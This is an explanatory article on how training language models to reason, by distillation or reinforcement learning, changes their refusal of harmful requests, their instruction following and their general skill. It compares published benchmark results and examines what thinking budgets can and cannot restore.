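# Reasoning training, safety and general ability in language models, and what adaptive thinking budgets can restore

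## What are reasoning models and thinking budgets?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made these models widely known, and by late 2026 most leading models work this way. The training greatly improves performance in mathematics and programming, but several studies find that the resulting models may refuse fewer harmful requests, follow instructions less exactly and lose some general skill. Since the intermediate steps are only text, a developer can often shorten them or leave them out. Whether this reverses the losses depends on whether they come from the steps themselves or from the changes that training made to the model's weights.

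### From base model to chat model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the weights.

In pretraining, developers start with random weights and adjust them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes as having "knowledge without behavior". A base model may well continue a question with more questions. The next stage is instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. In the standard sequence described in the textbook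 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people then compare pairs of the model's replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Safety training mostly uses the same methods with different data. The model learns from example replies that decline harmful requests and from rewards that favour safe behaviour. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe", according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so any later training that adjusts those weights can disrupt it.

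Developers often limit such disturbance with a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each possible next token, weighted by the first model's probabilities: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)). The result is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the first model puts more weight on tokens that are improbable under the second. For example, an old model might open its reply to some harmful request with a refusal nine times in ten, and a retrained one only five times in ten. If there is only one other possible opening, the divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The order matters, since the divergence of the old model from the new is about 0.37. Developers subtract a multiple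 of the divergence from the reward, which penalizes a model for drifting far from a chosen reference model.

### From chat model to reasoning model

Even an ordinary chat model will often write out its reasoning steps if the user adds "Let's think step by step". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this prompting technique from reasoning models, which produce the steps without being asked. It also notes that, apart from a few experimental designs, the two kinds of model do not clearly differ in structure. The difference is in the training, which is done in two main ways.

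Distillation is the cheaper method. A stronger reasoning model writes out its steps and answers for a set of questions, developers filter the results, and the new model learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This can take very little data. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) studied the following models, each listed with its parent model, the one its developers started from.

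| Reasoning model | Parent model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32B-Instruct | Distillation on 114,000 examples |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation on 1,000 examples |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation on 800,000 examples, 200,000 of them general |
| QwQ-32B | An unreleased checkpoint | RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and RL in alternation |

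RL with checkable answers needs no teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, by having it attempt each question 16 times. A simple program checked each attempt by comparing the final result with the known answer or by running the code against tests. Attempts earned one reward for being correct and another for placing the reasoning between the right markers. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

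Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of reasoning grew much longer although nobody had told it to write more. The reward covered correctness and format, but not refusing, tone or keeping to a word limit. Only the KL penalty limited drift in those habits, and only loosely. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. Because the reference model kept changing, the penalty slowed the drift but did not cap the total distance from the starting point.

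DeepSeek trained the finished DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. It started with a few thousand example conversations, applied RL, then ran SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other tasks, and ended with a second round of RL that added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The safety reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary. DeepSeek used both rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure to these learned rewards risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws. Models described as "trained by RL" can therefore have had very different amounts of safety work.

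Any claim that reasoning training reduced a model's safety or general ability depends on the parent model used for comparison. The distilled models in the table started from finished chat models that already had safety training, so they can easily be compared before and after reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 started from a base model, so it has no earlier chat version to compare. Even a chat model is sometimes not a clean baseline, because it may also have been trained on reasoning data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the "Instruct" and "Think" versions of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models share a stage of SFT on reasoning data, because that stage improved the Instruct version's mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

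### The reasoning trace

Suppose a user asks how long a train was moving if it left at 9:40, arrived at 13:15 and stood still for 25 minutes on the way. A reasoning model might produce the following (an invented example, with the two markers put into words):

> *(start of thinking)* 9:40 to 12:40 is 3 hours, and 35 more minutes makes 13:15, so the whole trip took 3 hours 35 minutes. Wait, the question is about time spent moving, so I need to subtract the 25-minute stop. 3:35 minus 0:25 is 3:10. *(end of thinking)* The train was moving for 3 hours and 10 minutes.

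The text between the markers is the reasoning trace. Real traces are usually far longer. Morrison and colleagues report that Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote traces averaging more than 10,000 tokens during RL.

The model writes the final answer by the same procedure as everything else, one token at a time from all the text so far, and by then that text includes the trace. In symbols:

P(trace, answer | request) = P(trace | request) × P(answer | request, trace)

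Arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning trace become part of the input to the answer, as do arguments that a dangerous request is probably harmless.

Longer traces also take more time and cost more money, because models generate tokens one after another and providers charge for them. A sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of the company's developer documentation, shows 348 output tokens, of which 312 were used for thinking. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers who use its models through the programming interface pay for reasoning tokens that they cannot see, and those tokens also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Training a reasoning model can also take more energy. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used 17 times as much datacenter energy as post-training its Instruct counterpart, and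 87% of that energy went to generating attempts for RL.

### Budgets, switches and adaptive thinking

A thinking budget is a limit or target for the number of tokens in a model's trace. Zhao and colleagues set this budget to zero for unchanged reasoning models by inserting the end-of-thinking marker right after the request, so the models went directly to the answer.

Developers train a hybrid model to answer with thinking on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes fine-tuning the larger models on a mixture of examples, some with a full reasoning trace and some with an empty one. When a user turns thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty trace and the model continues from there. For intermediate budgets, the software halts the trace once it reaches a length the user has chosen, inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model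 must answer now, and closes the trace. The Qwen team never trained the models on half-finished traces; the ability to answer from them was a by-product of learning the two extremes. Caps can also stop a model from reasoning endlessly. The evaluations in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used a limit of 32,000 tokens because two small Qwen models never stopped reasoning on some prompts.

Adaptive thinking means that the model, or some mechanism outside it, chooses for each request whether to think and for how long. In Anthropic's version, Claude chooses, and the developer sets only an "effort" level, which the company describes as soft guidance rather than a token count. OpenAI offers a similar scale, running from none to max on some models. Direct control over thinking is becoming rarer among closed models. Anthropic rejects requests to disable thinking or fix its token budget on Claude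 Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the smaller Haiku 5.5 still lets developers turn thinking off at most effort levels. Several open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 as listed by the hosting company Together AI, are still hybrids that think by default but can also answer without thinking. Researchers who want to force an empty reasoning trace will often have to use models like these.

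None of these controls changes the model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next. A budget changes either the text that the weights operate on or the point at which the software cuts that text off. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes methods that update a model's state from methods that use more computation on a request, typically with no lasting effect.

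### Changed weights or the written trace

A reasoning model may comply with a harmful request its parent would have refused because training changed its weights, making it less likely to refuse whatever it writes first. Alternatively, the model might still refuse if it answered at once, but its reasoning trace leads it to comply. A missed instruction or a wrong fact can have either cause too. A thinking budget can act only on the trace, so damage to the weights has to be repaired with more training or avoided by training the model differently in the first place.

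An experimenter can try to separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of thinking by giving the same requests to the parent model, the reasoning model with an empty trace, and the reasoning model with a full trace. If the refusal rates were a hypothetical 95%, 70% and 50%, the first 25-point drop would come from the changed weights, since it appears even with an empty trace. The other 20 points would be lost only when the model thinks.

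This way of separating the effects of the weights from those of the trace is only approximate. The weights also determine what goes into the trace, so a harmful trace may itself be a product of changed weights. Emptying the trace creates another problem for models such as s1.1-32B, whose reasoning training consisted entirely of examples with long traces. If such a model does badly with an empty trace, it may have lost the skill, or the unfamiliar format may be interfering. Hybrid models avoid the format problem, but they have been through an extra round of training that the others have not.

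### How researchers measure the losses

A handful of tests recur in this research:

- StrongREJECT consists of requests for specific, harmful information, and measures whether a model refuses or gives useful help.
- WildJailbreak contains harmful requests both in plain form and inside elaborate disguises (jailbreaks), along with harmless requests that resemble them.
- HEx-PHI is a set of plain harmful instructions, sorted by categories that AI companies' usage policies prohibit.
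- IFEval measures exact obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword three times.
- MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with about 12,000 difficult questions from many disciplines.
- AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students. It has only 30 questions a year, each with a number as its answer, so one question is worth over three percentage points, and careful evaluators average many attempts.
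- GPQA asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

The usual measure on the three safety tests is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to misread on its own, because a model that refused every message would score 100%. Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when someone asks how to kill a process on their computer. WildJailbreak includes harmless lookalikes to catch this. If switching thinking off raises a model's refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 90% but also raises its refusals of harmless lookalikes from 5% to 60%, the model has mostly become worse at telling the two apart.

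The scoring can also overstate the safety of a damaged model. Zhao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade the StrongREJECT responses, and instructed it to count a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request, or nothing specific enough to help. A model that can no longer give a useful answer therefore gets the same score as one that declined. This matters most when thinking is off, because an intervention that weakens a model's answers in general can then look like a safety gain.

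## How much do models lose when they are trained to reason?

Zhao and colleagues ran six tests on four distilled reasoning models and on the chat models they were trained from. One reasoning model followed instructions about half as often as its original chat model and refused about half as many undisguised harmful requests. Another lost much less, and it resisted disguised harmful requests better than its original chat model. Later studies with other tests and judges mostly agree that distillation can do serious damage, but they find much less damage from RL.

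### Four models and their parents

The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro and LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions from which they dropped the mathematics, coding and reasoning parts. They measured instruction following with IFEval, where a response scores only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt, and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10. To test safety, they also had GPT-4o judge whether the models refused each of StrongREJECT's plain requests and WildJailbreak's disguised ones.

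The table gives the parent's score first and the reasoning model's second. All columns except MT-Bench are percentages, and higher is better throughout.

| Reasoning model (parent) | IFEval | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | StrongREJECT refusals | WildJailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 67.84 → 34.20 | 7.94 → 7.33 | 54.44 → 39.04 | 36.34 → 20.81 | 95.21 → 37.29 | 10.70 → 12.45 |
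| OpenThinker-32B (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 77.26 → 54.16 | 8.32 → 8.16 | 67.07 → 58.13 | 53.85 → 45.47 | 95.00 → 46.04 | 13.30 → 5.80 |
| s1.1-32B (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 77.26 → 37.34 | 8.32 → 7.98 | 67.07 → 43.77 | 53.85 → 34.42 | 95.00 → 49.38 | 13.30 → 4.90 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) | 89.83 → 76.89 | 8.11 → 8.03 | 70.54 → 71.57 | 60.30 → 54.09 | 95.63 → 89.17 | 19.50 → 28.25 |
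| QwQ-32B (no parent tested) | 75.60 | 8.51 | 72.94 | 68.64 | 95.00 | 10.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (no parent tested) | 83.92 | 8.68 | 82.50 | 72.00 | 95.62 | 10.75 |

s1.1-32B, the model that obeyed instructions half as often, fell from 77.26 to 37.34 on IFEval, from 67.07 to 43.77 on MMLU-Pro, and from 95.00 to 49.38 on StrongREJECT. (The paper's text puts the IFEval fall at 47.38%, but the scores in its table give 52%, so the raw scores are the better guide.) The training did improve reasoning, as intended. In the AAAI-26 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report a combined reasoning score of 51.27 for the parent model and 71.27 for s1.1-32B.

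OpenThinker-32B has the same parent as s1.1-32B and reached almost the same reasoning score, 72.73. It kept considerably more general skill, scoring 58.13 on MMLU-Pro and 54.16 on IFEval, even though its developers trained it on 114,000 examples and s1.1-32B had only 1,000. More reasoning data therefore does not automatically mean a larger loss of general skill. But OpenThinker-32B's refusal rate fell slightly further than that of s1.1-32B, to 46.04%. So a model can keep much of its general ability and still lose half its refusals, which suggests that the two losses have at least partly separate causes.

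### How uneven the losses are

R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the mildest losses. Its combined reasoning score rose from 52.37 to 66.90, and its MMLU-Pro score did not change. However, its IFEval score fell from 89.83 to 76.89, and its StrongREJECT score fell by about 6 points. It refused 28.25% of WildJailbreak requests, compared with 19.50% for its parent model.

The model's LiveBench average combines gains and losses. Its data analysis score rose from 51.75 to 56.95, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the large amount of code-formatted text in its training data. Its score fell from 85.36 to 71.94 on instruction following and from 43.79 to 33.11 on language comprehension.

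The 200,000 general examples among this model's 800,000 may well have helped keep its losses mild, but the comparison cannot isolate their effect because the model is also more than twice the size of the others and comes from a different family. Size may matter too. OpenThinker-7B lost more than OpenThinker-32B on nearly every test, and its StrongREJECT refusals fell by 58 points.

MT-Bench scores hardly moved. The largest drop was 0.61 on the ten-point scale, for OpenThinker-7B, which also lost half its IFEval score. A judge that grades the overall quality of a conversation will probably deduct little for a response that runs over its word limit or ends with the wrong phrase, while IFEval's program gives it no credit. A casual user might notice little wrong with these models, but a developer whose software depends on exactly formatted output would quickly notice the errors.

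A gap of one or two points in the table, such as OpenThinker-7B's apparent gain on WildJailbreak, is best read as no change. The paper reports some of the same scores again in a table on shorter thinking, and the two tables do not always agree. On IFEval, R1-Distill-Llama-70B scores 76.89 in one table and 75.60 in the other, and OpenThinker-7B scores 34.20 and 32.72.

### What this comparison leaves open

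The study contains no before-and-after measurement for RL. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 refused about 95% of StrongREJECT's requests, as often as the ordinary chat models did, and scored well on everything else except WildJailbreak. Without scores from before their training, we can't tell how much they lost, if anything. In the conference version, Zhao and colleagues removed both models from the main table and said that such shifts are hard to measure because the checkpoints are missing.

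WildJailbreak has a different problem, which is that the parent models refused few of its requests even before reasoning training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused only 13.30%, so its descendants could fall by at most 13.3 points. OpenThinker-32B fell by 7.5 points, which is much less than its 49-point fall on StrongREJECT but more than half of its parent's refusals.

GPT-4o was also the only judge of safety. It counted useless StrongREJECT answers as refusals, so the true losses on that benchmark may be somewhat larger than the measured ones. For WildJailbreak, its instructions had the opposite effect and penalized damaged models, because any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, however inaccurate.

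### The same models under other judges

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, retested s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B against the same parent without using GPT-4o. They gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. One automatic judge, a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, labelled each response harmful or harmless, and another scored it from 0 to 4. The share of harmful responses was on average 24.75 percentage points higher for the two distilled models than for the parent (95% confidence interval 22.7 to 26.7).

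The researchers began every model's response, including the parent's, with "Let's think step by step", so the parent was not safer simply because it answered immediately. The increase in harmful responses also depended on the subject. OpenThinker-32B gave harmful responses to 33% of a general set of harmful questions, up from 10% for its parent, but on prompts asking for hate speech it did no worse than its parent (5.6% against 6.7%). In a related experiment, *Safety Tax* (2025) found a larger rise in harmful answers after reasoning training, from 16.7% to 60.4%.

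So safety drops whichever judge is used, but the absolute levels depend on the judge. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, the HarmBench classifier 80.9%, and a simple search for refusal phrases only 70.2%. They then used Llama Guard to grade R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and it rated 55.3% of the StrongREJECT responses and 67.2% of the WildJailbreak responses safe. GPT-4o had counted 89.17% and 28.25% as refusals. The model therefore handles StrongREJECT's plain requests far better than WildJailbreak's disguised ones by GPT-4o's count, but somewhat worse by Llama Guard's ratings.

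The two studies' results differ partly because they graded different things. A response can be safe without being a refusal, for instance when a model answers a disguised request with harmless generalities. Jiang and colleagues also graded the reasoning trace, so a model that wrote something dangerous in its trace and then declined got no credit. Across DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, 22.4% of the StrongREJECT responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Safety percentages from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly, and only the change between a parent model and its descendant, graded by the same judge, is much evidence of what the training did.

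R1-Distill-Llama-70B is again modestly less safe than its parent. Jiang and colleagues selected 350 prompts with the help of the safety classifier and had GPT-4o compare the two models' responses. GPT-4o rated the parent's response safer in 45.7% of comparisons and the reasoning model's safer in 32.3%.

### Choosing the right parent

DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1, and many safety studies use them. Jiang and colleagues list what each one started from. Only the 70B version started from a chat model, while the other five started from base models, which had never learned to refuse. Comparing one of those five with the chat model of the same size therefore compares two ways of training the same base model. It does not measure a loss, because the distilled model never had the chat model's safety training.

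This matters for *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study by the telecommunications company China Unicom. It compared each of the six distilled models with a chat model on a Chinese safety benchmark. Four did worse than their chat counterparts on multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content, and two did better. Refusal rates differed by less than five percentage points in every pair.

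Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and its R1 version are the only pair in which the chat model is the parent. The R1 version was less accurate at recognizing risky content (82.58%, down from 87.43%), but it refused slightly more often (55.08%, up from 52.48%) and gave half as many harmful answers (3.46%, down from 6.91%). On StrongREJECT's plain English requests, however, it had refused less often than its parent. The Chinese material in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest it explains a similar improvement in the 8B Llama model. Whatever the reason, a loss measured in one language and on one set of topics may not appear in another.

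### Losses after reinforcement learning

Cho and colleagues also supplied the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They tested six models trained by RL with checkable answers, each against its own starting model, and found that the average share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. From this they conclude that RL of this kind leaves safety intact. The average is a little kinder than the individual results, though. These are the shares of harmful responses on the largest of the five collections, with 1,000 prompts:

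| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
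| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics, first method | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics, second method | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The average fell because of the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful responses most of the time and had little safety to lose. All three models that started from chat models became slightly more harmful on this collection. The 32B model's rise of 5.8 points is well outside the margin of error, although its results barely changed on the four smaller collections. s1.1-32B, which started from the same model, rose by 40 points. RL did some damage here, but far less than distillation.

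DeepSeek's results are similar for general ability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for intermediate versions of the model, including those just before and after the first round of RL. In that round, accuracy on AIME rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, MMLU-Pro rose from 74.1 to 83.8, and IFEval stayed level (71.7 and 72.0). The only sign of harm among the general tests was a drop from 77.0 to 73.2 on ArenaHard, where a judge compares the model's responses with another model's. The final round, which added rewards for helpfulness and safety, raised IFEval from 78.1 to 83.3 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3. So a long round of RL on reasoning need not harm instruction following, at least when the model has only just learned to hold a conversation. These scores don't show whether it would harm a polished chat model, and they don't cover refusals.

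### When the loss fails to appear

By 2026, researchers had begun to ask how general the safety loss is. It is now called reasoning-induced misalignment, a term for any rise in compliance with harmful requests caused by reasoning or by training on harmless reasoning data. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to produce it in several small chat models by fine-tuning them on 10,000 distilled examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. They then gave each model the 300 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the responses.

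After training on reasoning data, two of the models gave roughly twice as many harmful answers. The rate rose from 10.00% to 20.33% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.33% to 25.33% in Qwen2.5-7B, or 31 and 36 more harmful answers out of 300. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, also fell by 11 points in the 3B model and 3 in the 7B. The models showed little improvement in reasoning. Their GPQA scores moved by less than three points, and most of the changes on AIME were within the variation between runs.

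The effect did not reappear in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. This is limited evidence of safety, because Zhu and colleagues counted a case only if safety got worse while reasoning held steady or improved. Ministral did not give more harmful answers, but the training made its reasoning much worse. Gemma's safety results were mixed and its AIME scores dropped. A 3B Qwen model trained on a different mathematics dataset was also not counted, because its reasoning scores fell.

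These results show that training on reasoning data does not always make a chat model less safe, but they also make it hard to predict which models will become less safe. Size alone does not protect a model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost about half its refusals in both of its distilled versions, while the 14B model from the same family avoided such a decline.

### Models whose makers add safety training

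Most of the large losses occurred in models trained on reasoning data and little else. OpenThinker's examples covered mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training for its distilled models, although R1, the model they were distilled from, had received some. By contrast, OpenAI used SFT to train its open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning trace, then reinforced this with RL, using a judge that took safety into account.

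*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares the safety of 32 open models. The models distilled from R1 were consistently less safe than the models they came from. Yet the three safest of all 32 were reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The ranking uses each model's worst results under adversarial pressure and counts a response as safe only if both its reasoning trace and its answer are safe, which should put reasoning models at a disadvantage.

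But a high rank does not show that these models lost nothing when they were trained to reason. Their makers may have prevented a large loss or repaired one, and the finished model looks the same either way. Comparing models built from the same base gives a partial answer. The instruct version of Ministral 3 14B was safer than the reasoning version in all of Li and colleagues' tests. In two Qwen pairs, the reasoning version did worse on ordinary harmful requests but better under the strongest attacks.

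DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, are another such pair because they share a base model. DeepSeek tested both on 1,120 safety questions in Chinese and English, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 answered 25.2% of them unsafely and V3 17.6%. R1 did worse despite its safety rewards, but the gap is much smaller than the losses of s1.1-32B or OpenThinker. The gap was concentrated in questions about crime and harm to people, while the two models were about equal on discrimination. With the external filter that screens conversations in DeepSeek's public service, the rates fell to 8.5% for R1 and 5.3% for V3.

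The size of the gap again depends on whether graders see the reasoning trace. On HarmBench, without the filter, V3 had a safety score of 67.0 and R1 had 35.0. When graders saw only R1's final answers, it scored 58.0, so nearly three quarters of the gap came from the trace. That part of the gap matters most for services that show the trace to users.

To show how much reasoning training reduces the safety of a model that also gets safety training, developers would have to publish safety scores from before the model sees reasoning data and after every later stage. The Allen Institute for AI comes close in *Olmo 3* (2025), which gives safety results for its 7B reasoning model after SFT, after preference training and at the end of training. However, the SFT stage already contains the reasoning data, so even the first of these scores was measured after reasoning training had begun.

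## Why does reasoning training make models forget other skills?

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training that improves its mathematics can damage a skill it already had. Researchers call this forgetting. Distillation usually causes far more forgetting than RL does, and most explanations attribute this to the source of the training answers, which come from another model in distillation and from the model being trained in RL. But RL has also damaged general skills in some experiments, so training on a model's own answers does not fully prevent forgetting.

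### How training on one task affects another

Suppose a developer distils a chat model on long mathematics traces. For each token in a trace, the training software works out how sensitive that token's probability is to every weight, and then nudges all the weights so that the token becomes a little more likely. A request to draft an email passes through the same weights, so the probabilities for the email shift too. For a small step of size η, the shift is approximately:

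Δ ln P(b | email) ≈ η × [∇ ln P(a | problem) · ∇ ln P(b | email)]

Here a is the token from the trace, b is any token that might appear in the email, and ∇ is the list of sensitivities, one per weight. The product of the two lists is large and positive when the same weights raise both probabilities. This is likely if a and b are the same word, such as "Wait", in different contexts. The training objective covers only the teacher's mathematics, so it doesn't correct the probabilities in the email. Including well-written emails in the training data would counteract the change.

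SFT raises a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) most when the model would rarely have written that token. The increase is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token at 1% gets about ten times the increase of a token at 90%. Traces written by another model contain many improbable tokens, and SFT raises the scores of all of them, whether they are needed for the mathematics or only reflect that model's habits of phrasing.

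In RL the model trains on answers sampled from its current version, called on-policy samples. Most of the tokens in these answers were therefore already fairly likely, and the reward only shifts probability from the model's failed attempts to its successful ones. SFT minimizes the average of −ln P(answer | request) over the teacher's answers. RL minimizes a similar quantity, the average of −A · ln P(answer | request) over the model's own answers, where A is the advantage.

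SFT and RL also treat alternative solutions differently. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Many hands have several solutions. SFT makes the solution in the training data more likely at the expense of every other answer, even correct ones, whereas RL rewards any formula that works.

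### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models to see whether gains in mathematics carry over to other work. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning (science, code, planning and healthcare exams) and four that need little reasoning. The last four were IFEval, CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts) and HaluEval (recognizing false statements).

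To compare models, they defined a transferability index. For each benchmark, they divided the change in score by the parent model's score. They then averaged these relative changes within each group and compared the result with mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative change in the group) ÷ (average relative change in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the group improved half as much as mathematics in relative terms. A negative index means that the group got worse while mathematics improved. These are some of the results:

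| Reasoning model | Starting model | Training | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | −25.3 | −166.3 |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 13.4 | −36.8 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 16.0 | −24.5 |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT | 16.8 | −6.7 |
| General-Reasoner 14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 147.7 | −56.6 |
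| General-Reasoner 14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 262.9 | 38.9 |
| SimpleRL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| SimpleRL Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | RL | 88.5 | 76.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | RL | 15.8 | −6.8 |

In the full list, all nine SFT models have a negative non-reasoning index, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. However, all the RL models started from base models, and seven of the nine SFT models started from finished chat models. A base model has less skill at following instructions to lose, so this comparison favours RL. The two General-Reasoner models avoid this problem because they share a base model, and SFT still damaged non-reasoning skills while RL did not.

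### The same mathematics, by SFT and by RL

Huan and colleagues then ran their own controlled comparison, training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems with either SFT or RL. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. They trained one model on solutions written with thinking on and another on solutions written with thinking off. For RL, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for a correct final answer, with no KL penalty.

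| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
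| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Non-reasoning average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

SFT on thinking traces and RL taught the model about the same amount of mathematics, but only SFT badly hurt its non-reasoning skills. The average of the four non-reasoning benchmarks was 45.7 before training, and it fell to 21.1 with SFT but rose to 53.2 with RL. IFEval fell from 69.2 to 42.3 with SFT and barely changed with RL. On the other reasoning benchmarks, SFT helped with science and planning but hurt code.

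Most of RL's apparent improvement in general skill comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0. The RL model's non-reasoning index is 29.3, but without CoQA it would be about 5. The safer conclusion is that RL left these skills intact rather than improved them.

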